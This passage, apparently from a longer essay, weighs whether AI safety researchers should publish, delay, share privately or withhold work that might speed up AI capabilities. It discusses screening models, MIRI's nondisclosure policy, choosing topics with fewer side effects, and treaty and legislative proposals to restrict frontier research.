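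One of their arguments is that somebody who takes on an important project may keep away a more competent person who would have succeeded, and the loss is then as large as the success would have been. This crowding out could happen in AI safety without any capability externality, for example if a flawed way of testing models became so standard that nobody looked for a better one.

They also argue that a project's effect is the product of many factors. That explains why some effects are huge, but not why some are harmful, which requires at least one factor that can be either positive or negative. In AI safety, that factor could be whether safety teams or capability teams get more out of an idea. This matters more the better the idea works and the more widely it spreads.

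Someone who justifies a research program by its rare successes should therefore also count its rare harms, though none of this shows that the harmful tail is as heavy as the beneficial one.

It also matters whether the papers that help safety the most are also the ones that advance capabilities the most. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) gives a mathematical example of each possibility. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that people know how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If safety insights are like that, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. If safety insights are more like probability theory, the ones that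 explain the most could also do the most for capabilities.

RLHF is closer to the second case, and interpretability may turn out to be too. When the work that helps safety overlaps that much with the work that advances capabilities, an author can't avoid the harm by holding back a few papers that hardly matter for safety.

### What a screen for dangerous papers would do

Suppose a safety field produces 1,000 papers, one of which contains a key insight, and reviewers screen them all before publication. The reviewers have an 80 percent chance of flagging the paper with the key insight, and they wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. That makes about 50 false alarms, so a flagged paper has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing the key insight.

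Withholding every flagged paper removes 80 percent of the expected harm and only about 5 percent of the papers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much good the flagged papers would do. If a thousand papers add up to a year of safety progress, the average paper contributes about nine hours. The table compares this with the expected harm from publishing one paper, again assuming that a key insight brings AI forward by six months and that faster AI does ten times as much harm as safety progress does good.

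| Rate of key insights | Chance that a flagged paper contains one | Harm from publishing a flagged paper | Harm from publishing an unflagged paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 690 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 70 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 1 in 35,000 | 0.05% | 20 hours | 0.3 hours |

In all three cases, an average flagged paper does more expected harm than good. In the lower two rows, the unflagged papers are clearly worth publishing, so the screen is useful even though almost every flag is a false alarm. But if a rival would have published the key insight two weeks later instead of six months, every harm shrinks by a factor of 13. In the bottom row, a flagged paper then does about an hour and a half of harm, and the reviewers should approve it.

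Real reviewers would probably do worse than these hypothetical ones. If ratings follow bell curves, the hypothetical reviewers would rank the key insight above a random ordinary paper 96 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for one of the better forecasters of citations. A screen with 83 percent accuracy on this measure would have to flag about 31 percent of ordinary papers to catch four out of five key insights.

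Reviewers also have options between publishing a flagged paper and withholding it. Suppose somebody else would publish the key insight in six months, but the field would otherwise wait two years for a typical safety finding. Delaying flagged papers by three months then prevents half of the acceleration from a key insight and loses an eighth of the benefit of each safety finding. Alternatively, authors could share flagged papers with a trusted group. Suppose this group would produce 60 percent of the benefit and the idea has a 20 percent chance of leaking at once. The table shows the effect of each option on the field as a whole.

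| Flagged papers are | Expected acceleration prevented | Safety benefit lost, if the tails are unrelated | Safety benefit lost, if the key insight supplies a third of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed by three months | 40% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Shared privately | 64% | 2% | 12% |
| Never published | 80% | 5% | 30% |

Delay works well in this example because other researchers would soon find the capability idea but not the safety findings. If the capability idea were a key insight that nobody else would find for ten years, a three-month delay would prevent only 2 percent of the acceleration. None of the options prevents acceleration at the frontier if a leading lab already uses the idea.

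A delay also allows time for a second review. If that review flags 90 percent of real key insights and clears 90 percent of false alarms, about five false alarms remain, and a paper that both reviews flag has a one-in-eight chance of being a real key insight. This works only if the second review can catch the first one's mistakes, so it would help much less if both groups of reviewers had the same wrong idea of what a breakthrough looks like.

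### Publishing by default and reviewing case by case

Many safety researchers publish almost everything because they want to attract people to a small field and because outsiders can find mistakes only in work they can read. Some, including Lawrence Chan, also want to see examples of serious harm before they accept the drawbacks of secrecy.

They also argue that secrecy makes researchers worse at judging their own ideas. Newcomers to AI often have ideas that seem powerful, and most of these fail or turn out to be old. Testing the ideas would show this quickly, but a newcomer who is too worried to test them goes on believing they are dangerous and learns less about AI. This is a good reason to let newcomers experiment but a weaker reason to publish, since anyone who finds something alarming can still keep it private.

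A middle position is to decide case by case. Supporters would publish work that helps safety much more than capabilities, and show riskier work to a few trusted people first. They expect a small number of decisions to account for most of the impact. They also treat publication as a matter of degree. A technical forum post may reach a few hundred people, most of them working on safety, whereas a conference paper or a popular social media thread reaches many capability researchers.

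Case-by-case review adds little burden because it leaves most papers alone. But it relies on somebody noticing the exceptional paper, and people have shown little ability to do that from an idea alone. Review is more useful when an author has already seen an unexpected improvement in an experiment. Some researchers also object that the review comes too late, because an author whose project would be too risky to publish should usually have worked on something else.

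### Keeping research within a group

Soares would let a trusted network share sensitive interpretability findings privately, and accepts that this would slow research down. But Soares thinks making direct capability research private matters much more, and that closing off interpretability research too early would hinder the field's growth.

Hardly any of the necessary infrastructure existed when Soares proposed this in 2023. Supporters suggested confidentiality agreements, shared lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet. When somebody asked how a trusted cluster could extend beyond one organization, a supporter of closed research could only suggest keeping the work within a single research group.

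The larger such a network is, the more likely it is to leak. If each member has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking an important finding, the yearly chance of a leak is about 10 percent for a group of 10 and about 40 percent for a group of 50. A small group keeps secrets better but loses more of the benefit. Including members who work at leading labs is also difficult, because they may be best placed to make AI safer but also have colleagues who could use the finding immediately.

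MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping results private by default went further. Fear of capability side effects was only one motive. MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic questions, such as what it means for an AI system to reason about the real world. It thought its half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders, and writing them up took time.

MIRI said that secrecy also helped the researchers think. Some had been avoiding whole areas of thought because an idea there might help capabilities, and checking every idea for danger was exhausting. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the policy, they could explore an idea with colleagues and wait to judge its dangers until they were considering sharing it more widely. These were the researchers' own impressions, and having a quiet week without email might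 also have helped.

MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems. It also expected some delays to be very long, because people may need five or ten years to see where a basic insight leads.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the non-public project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed." Soares did not know whether to blame the way MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some of the staff left. MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default but published some, including a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents.

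The project's failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because ambitious theoretical projects often fail in public too. But outsiders couldn't point out flaws during the work, and they have had little chance to learn from it since. We also can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, because a project that didn't achieve its aims may have had no key insight to leak.

### Not publishing at all

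A few people think safety researchers should stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. They argue that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and with far more money, so nearly any insight will help capabilities more. They also think safety researchers have less need of other people's ideas. On this view, even a tiny boost to capabilities counts against publishing, and repeating an already public idea can do harm by drawing attention to it. They admit that safety research would be harder if nobody shared results, but they think publishing is worse.

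The case for this position depends on how much ordinary papers help capability and safety research, not on key insights. If the average ordinary paper did more harm than good, researchers would have reason to stop publishing even if every idea contributed equally. The number of researchers on each side is weaker evidence of who benefits than the position's supporters suggest, because a thousand capability researchers may have no use for a method of detecting deception that ten safety researchers badly need.

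Critics reply that nobody can work out how to make AI safe without thinking and talking about how AI works. If people keep their findings to themselves, each of them may spend months on an approach that another has already found to be hopeless, and more time is wasted as more people stay silent.

### Choosing topics with fewer side effects

Researchers can also try to avoid rare, large harms by choosing different topics. Supporters of this strategy still look for projects that could have an enormous effect on safety, but they also want researchers to measure how each method affects general capabilities.

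One example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything a model saw in training. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary photographs also tend to be better at this, so a team could report progress in safety after only building a better classifier. Even if the trend continued to perfect accuracy, anomaly detection would reach only about 88 percent, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. To show that a method helps safety in particular, the team would have to beat the score the trend predicts for a classifier of the same accuracy.

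Researchers can sometimes split a goal such as truthfulness into parts. A truthful model needs accurate beliefs, well-judged confidence and a disposition to report what it believes. Making its beliefs more accurate is ordinary capability research, but work on the other two parts mostly isn't. Supporters are similarly wary of training models on people's preferences between answers, because people prefer smarter answers. They would rather teach models ethical principles, which contain less information about how to do tasks well.

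This strategy avoids secrecy and should reduce the small, regular side effects of safety research. It is less reliable against key insights. The research on induction heads explained existing transformers without improving them, so it would have passed a test of this kind, yet it helped others design H3. The strategy can also lead researchers away from the most useful safety work if that work is also the work with the largest capability side effects.

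### Proposals for laws and treaties

All of these policies are voluntary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict the research itself. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

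Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea," but argue that limits on compute would not remain effective without them. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Another jump like the transformer, for which they cite the 7.2× estimate, could come with little warning.

The larger estimate of the transformer's gain would strengthen their case. An insight worth 352× at that scale would let a developer match a banned run of 10^24 operations with about 3 × 10^21, too few to need approval. By their figures for chip speed, 16 H100s could do this in about two days, and the treaty would let people keep that many without monitoring.

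*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries and companies comply with such restrictions. One is to make organizations that do high-risk research submit their results to inspectors before publication. Another is to make them register their plans before they start. Two American laws are precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, and a 1951 law lets the government block publication of patent applications that could endanger national security.

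Inspectors would have as much trouble recognizing key insights as everyone else, and Scher acknowledges that it is hard to predict where research will lead. A bomb design is also much easier to recognize than an idea that might improve AI. But another item on the list partly avoids this problem by having inspectors examine the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for relevant new methods. They could notice that a method is new years after somebody had the idea, without having to predict how much it will matter. Secret data centers would escape this check, as would many early experiments, since about half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed fewer than eight H100s.

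Scher leaves open which research governments should restrict, and warns that bad actors could use such restrictions for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could define the restricted research too broadly and stop harmless work.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules for it. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violating the ban or the pause. The summary covers developing and deploying AI systems but includes no rule about publishing research. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill,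 but that it has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### How far precaution can go

If nobody can recognize a key insight in advance, withholding every paper that could contain one, out of caution, would rule out nearly all research on AI and a good deal outside it. State-space models, for example, draw on control engineering, and diffusion models draw on physics. MIRI came close to this policy when it called many insights related to alignment "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless." Yet MIRI itself gave the example that a rule against publishing anything that might eventually help AI would have kept probability theory secret.

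Such a rule also gives contradictory advice. A withheld paper might have contained the one safety insight that would have prevented a catastrophe, and nobody could have known that in advance either. Someone who wants to avoid every small chance of a terrible outcome can neither publish the paper nor withhold it, and still has to compare how likely and how large the two effects are.

The rule's effect also depends on how many people follow it. Suppose safety researchers write one AI paper in 50, and each of their papers is as likely as any other to contain a key insight. If they all stopped publishing and nobody else did, the public would still see 98 percent of the key insights but none of the safety papers. A treaty that covered everyone would avoid this imbalance but restrict far more research.

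The people who favor caution set limits on it. MIRI applied its policy to its own work, where it thought deep insights were unusually likely, and expected to release its findings once it understood them better. Soares's request covers only findings that could significantly advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, and would lift them once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems. But they expect the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI."

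These limits make caution workable but leave part of the danger uncovered. A policy that covers only findings with an obvious use at the frontier would have missed the research on induction heads, and an exception for narrow applications would have exempted the transformer because it was presented as a translation system.
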